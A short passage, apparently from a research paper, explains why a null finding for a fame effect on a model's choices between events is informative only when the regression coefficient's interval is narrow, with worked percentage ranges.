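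Finding no effect of fame would be informative only if the estimates were precise. Suppose the regression put b3 between −0.2 and 0.2. If two events were otherwise equal but one had 100 times as many mentions, the model might choose the famous one from 28 to 72 per cent of the time, so a large bias would still be possible. If b3 were between −0.02 and 0.02, that range would narrow to between 48 and 52 per cent, and any effect of corpus frequency would have to be very small.
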